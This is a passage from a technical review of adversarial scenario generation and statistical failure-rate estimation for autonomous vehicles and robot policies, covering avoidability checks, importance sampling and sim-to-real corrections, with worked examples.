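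Some hazards don't show up in a camera image, such as a hot pan or a familiar box that is much heavier than usual. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find such hazards, and any test that starts from an edited photograph has the same limitation. A physics simulator can include the extra weight, but only if someone has thought to vary it.

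## When a generated failure is fair evidence

A search returns whatever failures its objective rewards, and some of them reveal little about the policy. Before a developer treats one as a defect, four questions need answers:

- Could a competent driver or robot have avoided it from the same starting point?
- Could the situation occur in reality?
- Did the policy cause it, or did another road user or an error in the test?
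- Would it also happen outside the simulator?

Realism and avoidability are separate checks, and a scenario can pass one and fail the other. An oncoming car that swerves across the centre line at close range is realistic but may be impossible to avoid. A pedestrian who runs into the road at 60 km/h from far away can be avoided, but no person runs that fast.

### Stopping distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its lane. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop.

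If the pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead, the car stops 3.75 metres short of them. At 20 metres, only 12.5 metres remain for braking, and the car hits them at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 12.5), or about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

At 20 metres, the car may be able to avoid the pedestrian by steering. A car that doesn't brake reaches the pedestrian 0.83 seconds after its reaction time ends. With a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the limit CrashDojo sets for its adversaries, it could move about 1.4 metres to the side in that time. That might be just enough to miss someone standing in the middle of the lane, if the next lane is empty. The estimate is generous because a real car takes time to start turning.

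The answer also depends on whether the test includes the approach. The same car could stop within 20 metres from 46 km/h, so slowing by 8 km/h beforehand would prevent the collision. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90 percent of its generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact. That doesn't show that a driver would have had a reason to act so early.

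Simple formulas for avoidability can be too lenient. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used language models to write collision scenarios for CARLA. They counted a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop. Their stopping distance assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² and adds a 1.5-metre margin, but leaves out reaction time. At 15 m/s it comes to 18.8 metres, so hitting the pedestrian at 20 metres would count as avoidable.

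By this rule, 39.8 percent of the collisions were avoidable under one policy for the ego vehicle's speed and 80.3 percent under another. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault.

### Looking for an escape

A more direct check is to search for a path that would have avoided the collision, as STRIVE does. Finding one shows that an escape was physically possible, although the search uses the other vehicle's future movements, which a driver doesn't know. A failed search is weaker evidence, because it may have stopped too early or tried too few manoeuvres. Jing and colleagues make the same point in the CrashDojo paper. For robots, RedVLA relies on people to confirm that the task can still be done safely.

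Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, check for an escape while the scenario is still unfolding. Their method uses the largest feasible region, which is the set of situations from which at least one way of driving avoids a collision. They define a value for each situation *s*:

*V*(*s*) = min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>t</sub> *h*(*s*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *h* is −1 while the gap between the ego vehicle and the adversary is more than 0.3 metres, and 16 otherwise. The formula finds the highest *h* during the run for each way of driving *π*, then takes the lowest of these values. *V* is therefore −1 if some way of driving keeps the gap above 0.3 metres throughout, and 16 if none does. Trying every way of driving would take too long, so a neural network trained on 300,000 simulated interactions estimates *V*.

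The program then chooses the adversary's next move in four steps:

1. A traffic model gives a probability to each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate.
2. The program keeps the 20 most likely.
3. Among those that leave the ego vehicle an escape, it picks the one that brings the two vehicles closest together.
4. If none leaves an escape, it picks the one with the lowest estimated *V*.

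On 1,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, the adversary hit a car that replayed its recorded path in 76.1 percent of cases. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, solved 86.5 percent of the scenes when it drove instead. Without the feasible region, the collision rate rose to 82.7 percent and Diffusion Planner solved 52.7 percent. A rival method, ADV-BMT, had the highest collision rate, 91.5 percent, but Diffusion Planner solved only 32.4 percent of its scenes.

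Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable, but the solution rate can't establish that, because a better planner might have avoided more of them. SaFeR's network also trained on some interactions in which Diffusion Planner was driving, which may favour SaFeR in this comparison. Scenes that a planner nearly always solves give its developer few failures to study.

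### A careful and competent driver

A policy should not be faulted for a collision that only a racing driver could have avoided. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, refers instead to a careful and competent human driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this standard in CARS, a method presented in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. After a collision, they rerun the scene with the adversary's path fixed and a reference driver in place of the tested policy. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original collision to the policy.

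Their main reference model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, follows the ego vehicle's original path and controls only its speed. It brakes gently when it might not be able to stop if the other vehicle braked hard, and harder as a collision becomes imminent. It also has a reaction delay. The researchers repeated the check with a Japanese model of a competent driver and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules that Corso and colleagues added to adaptive stress testing.

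The table shows the percentage of each method's collisions that the reference drivers avoided. The last column gives the average share of time that the adversary's motion exceeded physical limits.

| Method | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS | Beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 36.39 |
| SAFE-SIM | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 12.94 |
| CARS | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 0.04 |

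All three references avoided 73.8 percent of the CARS collisions, and all three failed to avoid another 2.2 percent. For the remaining 24 percent, whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on which reference the tester chooses.

STRIVE's figure of 7.3 percent is much lower than in an earlier study, where Rempe and colleagues found a safe path for 83.5 percent of its collisions. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different ego vehicles and different standards. The earlier search could use steering and was given the adversary's future motion, while the reference driver can only brake and has to react. A collision that this driver can't avoid may therefore still be avoidable.

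The same limit probably explains the weaker results on roundabouts, where vehicles often converge from the side. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 57.5 percent of the CARS collisions there, compared with 76.4 percent on Chinese highways. Xiao and colleagues restrict their claim to conflicts that braking can resolve. They tested only vehicles, so the method doesn't yet cover the pedestrian behind the van.

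### Plausible behaviour

The simplest plausibility check sets limits on motion, but researchers disagree about the limits. CARS allows up to 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration and CrashDojo allows up to 4, so a swerve at 3.5 would fail the CARS check but pass CrashDojo's.

Results from a simplified version of CARS show why testers need to check physical limits as well as avoidability. The main reference driver avoided 45.2 percent of the collisions this version generated, but the adversary stayed within the physical limits throughout in only a quarter of those scenarios. With the full method, 97.2 percent passed the physical check.

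SaFeR also limits the adversary to the most likely moves at each step. Its collision rate was 20.3 percent with 10 moves allowed, 76.1 percent with 20, and 79.4 percent with 50. Going from 20 to 50 made the adversary's speeds differ about three times as much from recorded driving. A series of individually likely moves can still add up to strange behavior, such as following the ego vehicle through every attempt to get away.

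Some researchers also require the adversary to obey traffic rules. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to choose a type of collision, one main adversary and up to two supporting vehicles. A program then selected a path for each vehicle and applied filters for traffic rules and physical motion. The filters eliminated red-light violations and cut road departures from 7.4 to 0.2 percent, but 13.0 percent of the results still exceeded the acceleration limit and 19.4 percent exceeded the sideways acceleration limit.

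Legal behaviour is also a poor definition of plausible behaviour. People run red lights, and a filter that rejects every such scenario removes a hazard the policy has to handle.

### What an attack success rate means

KG-ASG had an attack success rate of 92.60 percent against a car that replayed its recorded path. No policy was driving that car, so it could not brake or swerve in response. The figure therefore measures how reliably the method can aim one vehicle at another whose path it already knows. Against a learned driving policy, the rate was 39.00 percent.

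Wang and colleagues also tested three controllers that react to traffic, each on 500 scenes. If a controller avoided the collision, the program used the path the controller had just driven as the new target and tried again, up to five times. The program also adapted to how the car had escaped. For example, if the car had braked early, the program left it less room to brake.

| What drives the ego vehicle | Success without retries (%) | Success with up to five retries (%) |
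|---|---|---|
| Recorded path | 92.6 | not applicable |
| Learned policy | 39.0 | not reported |
| IDM, a car-following rule | 47.4 | 55.4 |
| Cruise controller | 44.6 | 51.8 |
| Expert controller | 39.0 | 53.0 |

The reacting controllers avoided between 53 and 61 percent of the first attacks, which proves that those attacks were avoidable. The rates with retries measure how often the program can find a collision when it has several chances, much like RedVLA's ten rounds, not how often a controller would crash in one encounter. Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing rates for a replayed car with rates for a car that reacts.

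Neither kind of rate measures how many of the successful attacks left the ego vehicle an escape. KG-ASG uses supporting vehicles to reduce the room for escape, and none of its filters checks that any room remains. It also attributes collisions in a narrower sense than CARS does, because it identifies which vehicle hit the ego vehicle, not whether a competent driver would have avoided the collision.

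That identification is still useful, because a version without the trained language model would look better on success rate alone, even though its results are harder to interpret. Its success rate was slightly higher, at 93.0 percent, but 43.6 percent of its scenarios involved multiple collisions, compared with none for the full method.

### Finding the cause

Re-running every collision with a reference driver takes effort, so some testers assign fault by rule. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulate reactive traffic in reconstructed streets and blame the ego vehicle for a collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Using this rule, they found that replayed traffic raises the total collision rate but undercounts the collisions that the ego vehicle causes. Replay can therefore make a policy look worse overall while hiding some of its mistakes.

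*ROCAS* (2024), a study of the causes of simulated accidents, likewise describes side and rear impacts on a stationary self-driving car as generally inevitable. Both rules would excuse a policy that stops for no reason in fast traffic or halts in the middle of a junction.

Failures can also be recorded incorrectly. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes 1,000 runs of an earlier tool, DriveFuzz, of which 169 ended in a recorded failure. A manual audit found that 13 of these were mislabeled and another 19 were uncertain, together almost a fifth of the failures. Even a correct label, such as "collision", identifies only the outcome, so a developer still has to find out whether the policy failed to detect the other car, misjudged its speed or planned a bad path.

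### Rendering faults

A policy may crash because the simulator drew the other car badly. This is a particular risk in adversarial tests on reconstructed streets, because a car that leaves its recorded path exposes sides that no camera captured.

Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *RECAST*. They generated a complete 3D model of a vehicle from one recorded image and inserted it into reconstructed streets. The policy under test, GTRS-Dense, faced a car that cut in, approached head-on or stood still. They ran each of 54 scenarios twice, once with the original reconstruction of that car and once with the new model, and kept everything else the same.

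The policy avoided a collision in 12 runs with the original reconstruction and in 34 with the new model. At least 22 of the 42 original collisions therefore depended on how the simulator rendered one vehicle. Faults in the new model's images may also have caused some of the 20 remaining collisions, and an unusually clean image could make a car easier to detect than it would be on the road.

AETHER deals with this problem by marking the moments when the images are unreliable. For each policy, Li and colleagues measure how well it detects objects as the car moves sideways from the recorded route, then divide that score by the score on the route itself. The car is in the trusted zone while this ratio stays above a chosen threshold and the car's heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one. A tester can then set aside collisions that happened outside the zone.

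A detector can still do much worse on a trusted rendered image than on a real one. UniAD's detection score was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on images rendered along the recorded route and 0.242 on images rendered three metres to the side. The score three metres to the side was 91 percent of the rendered score along the route, but only 64 percent of the score on real images.

Another check is to repeat the failure in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) accepts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used. This removes failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but not those caused by a fault that all three share. It could also discard a real failure if only one simulator reproduces the condition that causes it, such as a reflection on a wet road.

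### Many copies of one failure

A thousand generated collisions may all come from the same flaw. Corso and colleagues found this repetition in adaptive stress testing, and 150 of the 169 DriveFuzz failures included running a red light.

Testers therefore remove near copies and group the rest. *Dynasto* (2026) discards a failure if its recorded motion is too similar to another's, using a threshold calibrated on about 100 manually sorted examples. It then groups the remaining failures by meaningful events, because two cut-ins can look different in the raw data if one car starts slightly farther to the side.

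The number of distinct failures depends heavily on how they are grouped. *Teach-to-Crash* describes each scenario by the positions and rough speeds of the vehicles, and counts about 404 distinct groups of failures per run. *Dance of the ADS* (2024) sorts its collisions into 54 types by how the vehicles move. Neither figure is the number of defects, because one defect, such as failing to react to stationary vehicles, could cause many types of collision, and two defects could cause collisions that look the same.

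### From the simulator to the road

The most convincing check is to repeat the failure with a real vehicle, or with a real robot as in the Veo study. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did this on a test track with a car running Baidu's Apollo, a modular driving system. Two scenarios that had failed in simulation were run eight times in total. Five runs were unsafe, and one of those ended in a collision. In that run, the car braked for a hesitating pedestrian dummy, then repeatedly inched forward until it hit the dummy.

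The simulator was much less accurate about distances. In one scenario that was safe in simulation, the smallest gap was 5.85 metres there and 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the gap ranged from 3 to 14 metres across track runs. The simulator found situations worth testing, but a difference of a metre or two in its results means little. This is a problem for any avoidability check that depends on a few metres of stopping distance.

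More realistic images seem to help a simulator reproduce how a policy drives in reality. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared standard CARLA images with images from a reconstruction of the same street. With the reconstructed images, an end-to-end policy drove more like it had in reality. The evidence comes from one urban scenario.

Simulators also miss failures. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested driving networks on a small physical car and found some failures that occurred only in the real world. The car also tended to follow its course less accurately than in simulation, probably because of changing light and delays in its mechanical parts.

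The software may also differ. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) noted that a model can behave differently after developers convert and compress it for a vehicle's computer. A failure found in the original model might then disappear, or a new one might appear.

### Uses of unavoidable collisions

Discarding every unavoidable or implausible case would also lose information. Cui and colleagues, whose method is designed to avoid generating unavoidable collisions, warn that overly cautious limits make scenarios too easy.

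Generated failures can help locate where a policy starts to fail. A tester can move a pedestrian from 40 metres ahead to 10 metres, one metre at a time. Braking alone is enough to avoid a collision down to 26.25 metres. If a policy that only brakes starts to hit the pedestrian at 32 metres, it loses almost 6 metres to late or weak braking. The tester needs cases on both sides of the limit to measure that loss. Implausible behaviour can also be useful if it reveals a flaw that the developer can then reproduce with ordinary behaviour.

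Another use is to measure how severe a crash would be. With the pedestrian at 20 metres, a policy that brakes properly hits them at 8.7 m/s and one that never brakes hits them at 15 m/s. The first impact has a third of the energy, a difference that a count of collisions would miss. The severity levels in CARS instead grade how hard the reference driver has to brake to avoid the collision.

Average impact speed can mislead if it includes only runs that ended in a collision. A better policy may avoid the mild collisions but not the severe ones, which raises its average. A fair comparison uses the same scenarios for both policies and counts each avoided collision as an impact speed of zero.

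## Estimating how often a policy fails

A search for failures can't show how often a policy fails, because it picks the situations most likely to make the policy fail. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulated scenario where a car cuts in ahead. In every run, a program added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs when the errors were drawn at random from a fixed noise model. It crashed in 94.6 percent of 300 runs when adaptive stress testing chose the errors, and in 9 of 300 runs when the errors came from a diffusion model trained to produce varied failures.

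The planner and the scenario were the same each time, so the differences come from how the program chose the errors. Changing even one setting of the search can change the result. When Warner and colleagues raised the learning rate of adaptive stress testing from 0.0003 to 0.001, the collision rate fell from 96 to 3 percent.

The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Estimating the probability requires knowing how often each situation occurs naturally. A search that finds no failures doesn't establish a low failure rate, because such methods generally can't prove the absence of failures, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

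### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw situations as often as they occur naturally, run the policy in each and count the failures. Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of ending in a crash, and the runs are independent. After *n* runs, the estimated rate has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is very close to √(*p*/*n*) when crashes are rare. The margin of error is *z* times that, where *z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 90 percent. The relative half-width *β* is the margin of error as a fraction of *p*:

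*β* = *z*√(*p*/*n*)/*p* = *z*/√(*np*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ *z*²/(*β*²*p*)

The expected number of crashes, *np*, is therefore *z*²/*β*². For a margin of 30 percent at 90 percent confidence, this is 1.645²/0.3², or about 30. A tester has to observe about 30 crashes, however rare they are.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated a self-driving car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. It crashed in about one run in 6.3 million, a rate of 1.58 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. For this rate, the formula gives 1.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> runs, or 76 million kilometres of driving. At 100 km/h, a single simulator running in real time would take about 87 years. A margin of 10 percent would take nine times as long, and the runs would have to be repeated for each new version of the policy.

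If no run ends in a crash, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the crash rate *p*. The probability of *n* runs without a crash is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 2,000 truck runs without a collision therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate under that noise model is below about 0.15 percent. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 1.58 × 10<sup>−7</sup> would take 19 million runs without a crash.

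Robot tests are usually far smaller. If a robot succeeds in all 20 trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 83.2 percent, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The corresponding failure rate of 16.8 percent is slightly higher than the 15 percent from the 3/*n* rule because the survey uses a two-sided interval with only a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

These calculations assume independent trials, but robot trials often share an operator and a setup, so 20 trials run in one afternoon may provide less information than 20 independent ones. The calculations also assume that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. A tester who stops as soon as the results look good needs a sequential test, which accounts for early stopping.

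### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent in a test and reweights the results to recover their natural frequency. Let *P*(*x*) be the natural probability of situation *x*, *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, and *I*(*x*) equal 1 if the policy crashes and 0 otherwise. The crash rate is

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) × *I*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*)

The second sum is an average over situations drawn from *q*. The tester can therefore estimate it by drawing situations from *q*, counting each crash as the run's weight, *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), instead of 1, and dividing the total by the number of runs.

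Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 1 of every 10,000 passes, and the policy hits the pedestrian in 20 percent of those cases. The true crash rate is 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. A tester makes the pedestrian step out in half of all runs, so each run with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have a pedestrian and about 100 end in a collision. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which equals the true rate. Estimating the rate with a 30 percent margin of error takes about 270 such runs, compared with 1.5 million under plain sampling.

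In the ideal test, every run would end in a crash, and each type of crash would occur in its natural proportion. Every run would then have the weight *p*, the crash rate, so one run would give the exact rate. Designing that test would require knowing all the crashes and their rate in advance, so real methods can only approximate it.

Traffic makes this harder because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every driver's decisions. With eight cars making ten decisions a second, a ten-second run contains 800 decisions. The weight is about 3,100 if the test makes each chosen action 1 percent less likely than in real traffic, and about 0.0003 if it makes each one 1 percent more likely. Liu and Feng warn that such variation can make importance sampling very inefficient in complex scenarios.

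### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues limit this variation by changing very few decisions. Every tenth of a second, a formula estimates the danger that the other cars' possible moves would create within about a second. If the danger is negligible, all the cars drive naturally and the weight doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula selects one car and one dangerous move, such as cutting in, and a neural network sets the probability that the car makes this move. The car's other moves keep their natural proportions to one another, and the remaining cars still drive naturally.

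The network learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

−*I*(*x*) × *W*<sub>q</sub>(*x*) × *W*<sub>b</sub>(*x*)

where *W*<sub>q</sub> is the weight of the run under the network's current choices and *W*<sub>b</sub> is its weight under the rule that collects the training data. A run without a crash earns 0. A crash with a large weight earns a heavy penalty, because such crashes make the estimate unstable. The network therefore learns to produce a reliable estimate, which isn't the same as producing as many crashes as possible.

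Ordinary reinforcement learning stalls on this task because almost every step of driving contains no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the noncritical steps and joins the critical ones as if they were consecutive. On the two-lane highway, it removed 95.7 percent of training runs entirely and 99.78 percent of all steps. Feng and colleagues prove that deleting steps where no move could change the expected outcome does not change the average training signal and reduces its noise.

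If the network collects its own training data, it can reduce its penalties by no longer producing the crashes that are hard to estimate. In an experiment, a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous move a probability of 1 percent at critical moments.

The table shows how many simulated tests each method needed for a margin of 30 percent.

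| Road | Plain sampling | Dense reinforcement learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 1.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 9.1 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 940-fold |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.91 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 3.76 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 2,370-fold |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.21 × 10<sup>−3</sup> of the altered runs, about 20,000 times the natural rate. Reweighting gave an estimate that matched the natural rate of 1.58 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, within the precision of the experiment, so the average crash had a weight of about 4.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. If every crash had carried that weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. Because the weights were uneven, the experiment needed 91,000 tests, about ten times as many.

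The agreement with plain sampling is good evidence that the method works, but the check is imprecise. Feng and colleagues ran 2.34 × 10<sup>8</sup> plain tests, which would produce only about 37 crashes at the natural crash rate. The reference figure therefore has a margin of error of about 27 percent, so the comparison could not detect a bias smaller than that.

### Tests with a real car

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban track at Mcity, both in Michigan. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator, which tracked the real car's position and moved the virtual cars in response, so the Lincoln could collide with them without hitting anything real.

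Estimating the crash rate to within a 30 percent margin took about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Plain sampling would have taken about 25 million and 21 million. These savings are roughly a hundred times larger than those in simulation, but the researchers also used simpler driver models, because they expected the full traffic model to require around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The resulting crash rates apply to the car in that simplified traffic, not on public roads.

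The car ran Autoware, an open-source modular driving system, and received the virtual cars' positions by radio. Feng and colleagues also drew the virtual cars into the camera image, but Autoware did not have to detect them there. The experiment therefore tested the car's planning and control, but not the step from image to action that defines an end-to-end policy.

### How a reweighted rate can be wrong

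An importance sampling estimate depends on the natural frequencies the tester assumes. If pedestrians step out from behind the van in 1 of 5,000 passes, and the tester assumes 1 of 10,000, the estimate will be half the true rate no matter how many runs the tester does. Feng and colleagues built their main traffic model from large sets of recorded driving in Michigan. The model covers how vehicles move on different roads, but their method would need more data to include weather. The estimate for an end-to-end policy also depends on the simulated images. A world model with an optimism bias would miss some crashes, and weighting the runs could not recover them.

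The test must also give some probability to every situation that occurs naturally and can end in a crash. If no run contains a cyclist, the estimate leaves out every collision with one, and the results don't show that these are missing. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the test covers the natural distribution poorly. Tests built around failures from an earlier search run this risk because searches usually cover only some of the failures, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

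A few large weights can ruin the estimate even when the tester gives every situation a small probability. Suppose the policy in the van example has a second fault and clips the van in 1 of 100,000 passes without a pedestrian. The true crash rate is now 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Only half of the test's 1,000 runs have no pedestrian, so the chance that the test reveals this fault is about 0.5 percent. In about 199 of 200 such tests, the tester will miss the fault and report a crash rate of about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, with a margin of error that looks small. In the remaining test, the single clip has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 67 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one.

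### Importance sampling with a camera-driven robot

The weights depend on the situations, not on how the policy works, so the same mathematics applies to an end-to-end policy. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied it to π<sub>0.5</sub>, a VLA that controlled a real arm from camera images. The task was to put a banana on a plate. A small network, trained on 99 earlier runs, estimated the risk of failure from object positions in the first image. The researchers then chose risky arrangements more often and reweighted the results.

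In 50 trials, the estimated failure rate was 11.15 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6.22 to 16.72. Fifty plain trials at the same rate would give an interval of roughly 2 to 20 percent, and it would take about 140 to match the narrower interval. This is about a threefold reduction in trials, far less than the reduction of thousands of times in highway driving, but this failure was also not very rare.

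Even this interval may be too narrow. He and colleagues report an effective sample size of 12.44, which measures how evenly the weights are spread and would be 50 if all the weights were equal. If the weights average about 1, as they should, at least one trial had a weight of 4 or more. A failure in that trial alone would add at least 8 percentage points to the estimate. The interval also treats the 50 arrangements as a fair sample of a fixed set of possible arrangements, which may differ from those in a real kitchen. The test counted failures to complete the task, so it doesn't measure harm.

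The method could help more with a simulated four-legged robot, which failed in only 3.58 × 10<sup>−4</sup> of runs. About 120,000 plain runs would contain some 43 failures, while the altered runs contained at least 681. The policy received measurements of the robot's movement instead of camera images.

### Combining real and simulated robot trials

Researchers have also used importance sampling in simulation to estimate the safety of an end-to-end driving policy, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They add that the result can be biased because real environments are hard to model. Their own method, SureSim, uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. It applies a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference:

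estimate = average simulated score in all scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes. The tester repeats 50 of them on the real robot, making them paired scenes. In these 50, the policy succeeds 78 percent of the time in the simulator and 60 percent on the robot. The simulator overstates success by 18 points, so the estimated real success rate is 80 − 18, or 62 percent. This is higher than the 60 percent from the real trials alone because the paired scenes were slightly harder than average in the simulator.

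This helps only if the simulator predicts which scenes are hard. In statistical terms, the difference between real and simulated scores has to vary less than the real scores do. Otherwise, subtracting the simulated scores adds noise.

Badithela and colleagues first tested a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. They gave it about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and rebuilt each one in a physics simulator from a single photograph. The policy scored 0 if the arm grasped nothing, 0.5 for a successful grasp and 1 for completing the task, with additional intermediate scores on the real robot. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 objects tested on the real arm, the 90 percent interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding simulations of up to 700 other objects narrowed it to 0.16, which would have taken over 25 percent more real testing without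 the simulations. Each object's real score was an average of five runs, so testing the 60 objects took 300 runs of the arm.

They then tested π<sub>0</sub>, another VLA, with the objects in different starting positions. With four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20 percent of the real trials. With only the three easier positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help. A laboratory can't know whether simulations will help until it has run the paired trials.

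The guarantee for these intervals assumes that the paired and additional scenes come from the same distribution. In the experiment, the real objects were toys from the laboratory's collection, while the additional simulated objects came from a public library of 3D models. The researchers removed object types that had no real counterpart, but the rest could still be easier or harder to grasp than the toys, and the correction would not remove that difference.

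Laboratories can also save trials by changing what they measure. Estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 real runs in the worst case, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). The survey describes a comparison of two policies that needed 80 trials when each run counted only as a success or failure, but 18 when the score also measured progress. But progress scores can hide harm. A robot that lifts a glass and then drops it on the floor gets at least half marks under Badithela and colleagues' scoring.

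### The same approach for driving, and its limit

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used a closely related technique, control variates, for driving. It multiplies the simulated scores by a factor chosen to reduce the variance as much as possible. With *n* paired scenes, *k* additional simulations and a correlation of *ρ* between real and simulated scores, the share of the variance that remains is

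1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)

A correlation of 0.5 can therefore remove at most a quarter of the variance, even with unlimited simulations.

The researchers reconstructed real drives in a simulator and compared the car's smallest distance to another vehicle in each simulation with that in the original drive. At junctions, the correlation was 0.995. With 138 paired drives and 781 additional simulations, they estimated the average smallest distance as precisely as they would have with 807 real drives. The match was probably close partly because the simulated and real cars used the same policy in the same recorded scenes. For a real four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations barely improved the estimate.

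These results concern average distances and scores, which every run helps to estimate. The rate of rare crashes is much harder to estimate. Suppose a tester runs 60 paired trials, and nothing dangerous happens in either the simulator or the real world. By the 3/*n* rule, the simulator could still miss a dangerous outcome in up to 5 percent of scenes. Another million safe simulations would not lower that limit, because it depends on the number of real trials.

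## Training policies on the hazards that tests find

Developers can train a policy on the hazardous scenarios in which it fails a test. They supply a correction, which can be a label or a reward, then retrain the policy and test it again. In the van example, a label is a path that slows from 30 to 20 km/h before reaching the van, and training adjusts the policy to produce that path from the same camera images. A reward is a score for the whole rollout, with points for progress and a large penalty for hitting the pedestrian. The policy drives the scene many times, and training reinforces the driving that scored well.

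Training on labels requires a person or program that can provide a good answer, while training on rewards requires many rollouts and a simulator that predicts outcomes correctly. If a world model predicts a safe ending where the car would really crash, training rewards the dangerous plan.

Retraining can also create new failures. Henry Liu, who co-wrote the paper on the curse of rarity, calls this the seesaw problem in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). His team trains on near misses as well as crashes. In simulated tests, near misses occur about a thousand times more often than crashes, and each one includes a response that avoided a crash. The university reports a 90 percent improvement in safety performance at its Mcity test track, but its announcement gives no crash rates.

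### Fifty attacks on a copy of the planner

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz began by asking which part of a policy needs retraining (*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, 2026). They ran two camera-based policies, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on NeuroNCAP's staged collisions. They counted the other vehicle as detected if the policy found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres.

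DiffusionDrive detected the vehicle and still crashed in 27.8 percent of runs, and crashed without detecting it in 1.2 percent. By this definition, 95.9 percent of its collisions were planning failures, as were 95.8 percent of SparseDrive's. A stricter threshold of 70 percent lowers DiffusionDrive's share only to 89.3 percent. But a policy can detect a vehicle and still misjudge its speed or direction, so some of these failures may have begun in perception.

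The researchers therefore retrained only the planning stage. To find hazards for it, they wanted to use gradients through the policy itself, which KING leaves out. With camera images, they would also have had to calculate gradients through a video generator that needs 1.4 hours of GPU time for one 5.4-second scene.

They avoided this by building a copy of each policy that needs no images. The copy contains the policy's own planning stage, with its parameters frozen. A small adapter replaces the cameras and perception. It takes the true positions of the road users and lanes, and converts them into the internal features that the planning stage normally receives. Training the adapter minimises

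*λ*<sub>1</sub> × |*A*(*b*) − *c*|² + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × |*p*(*b*) − *τ*|²

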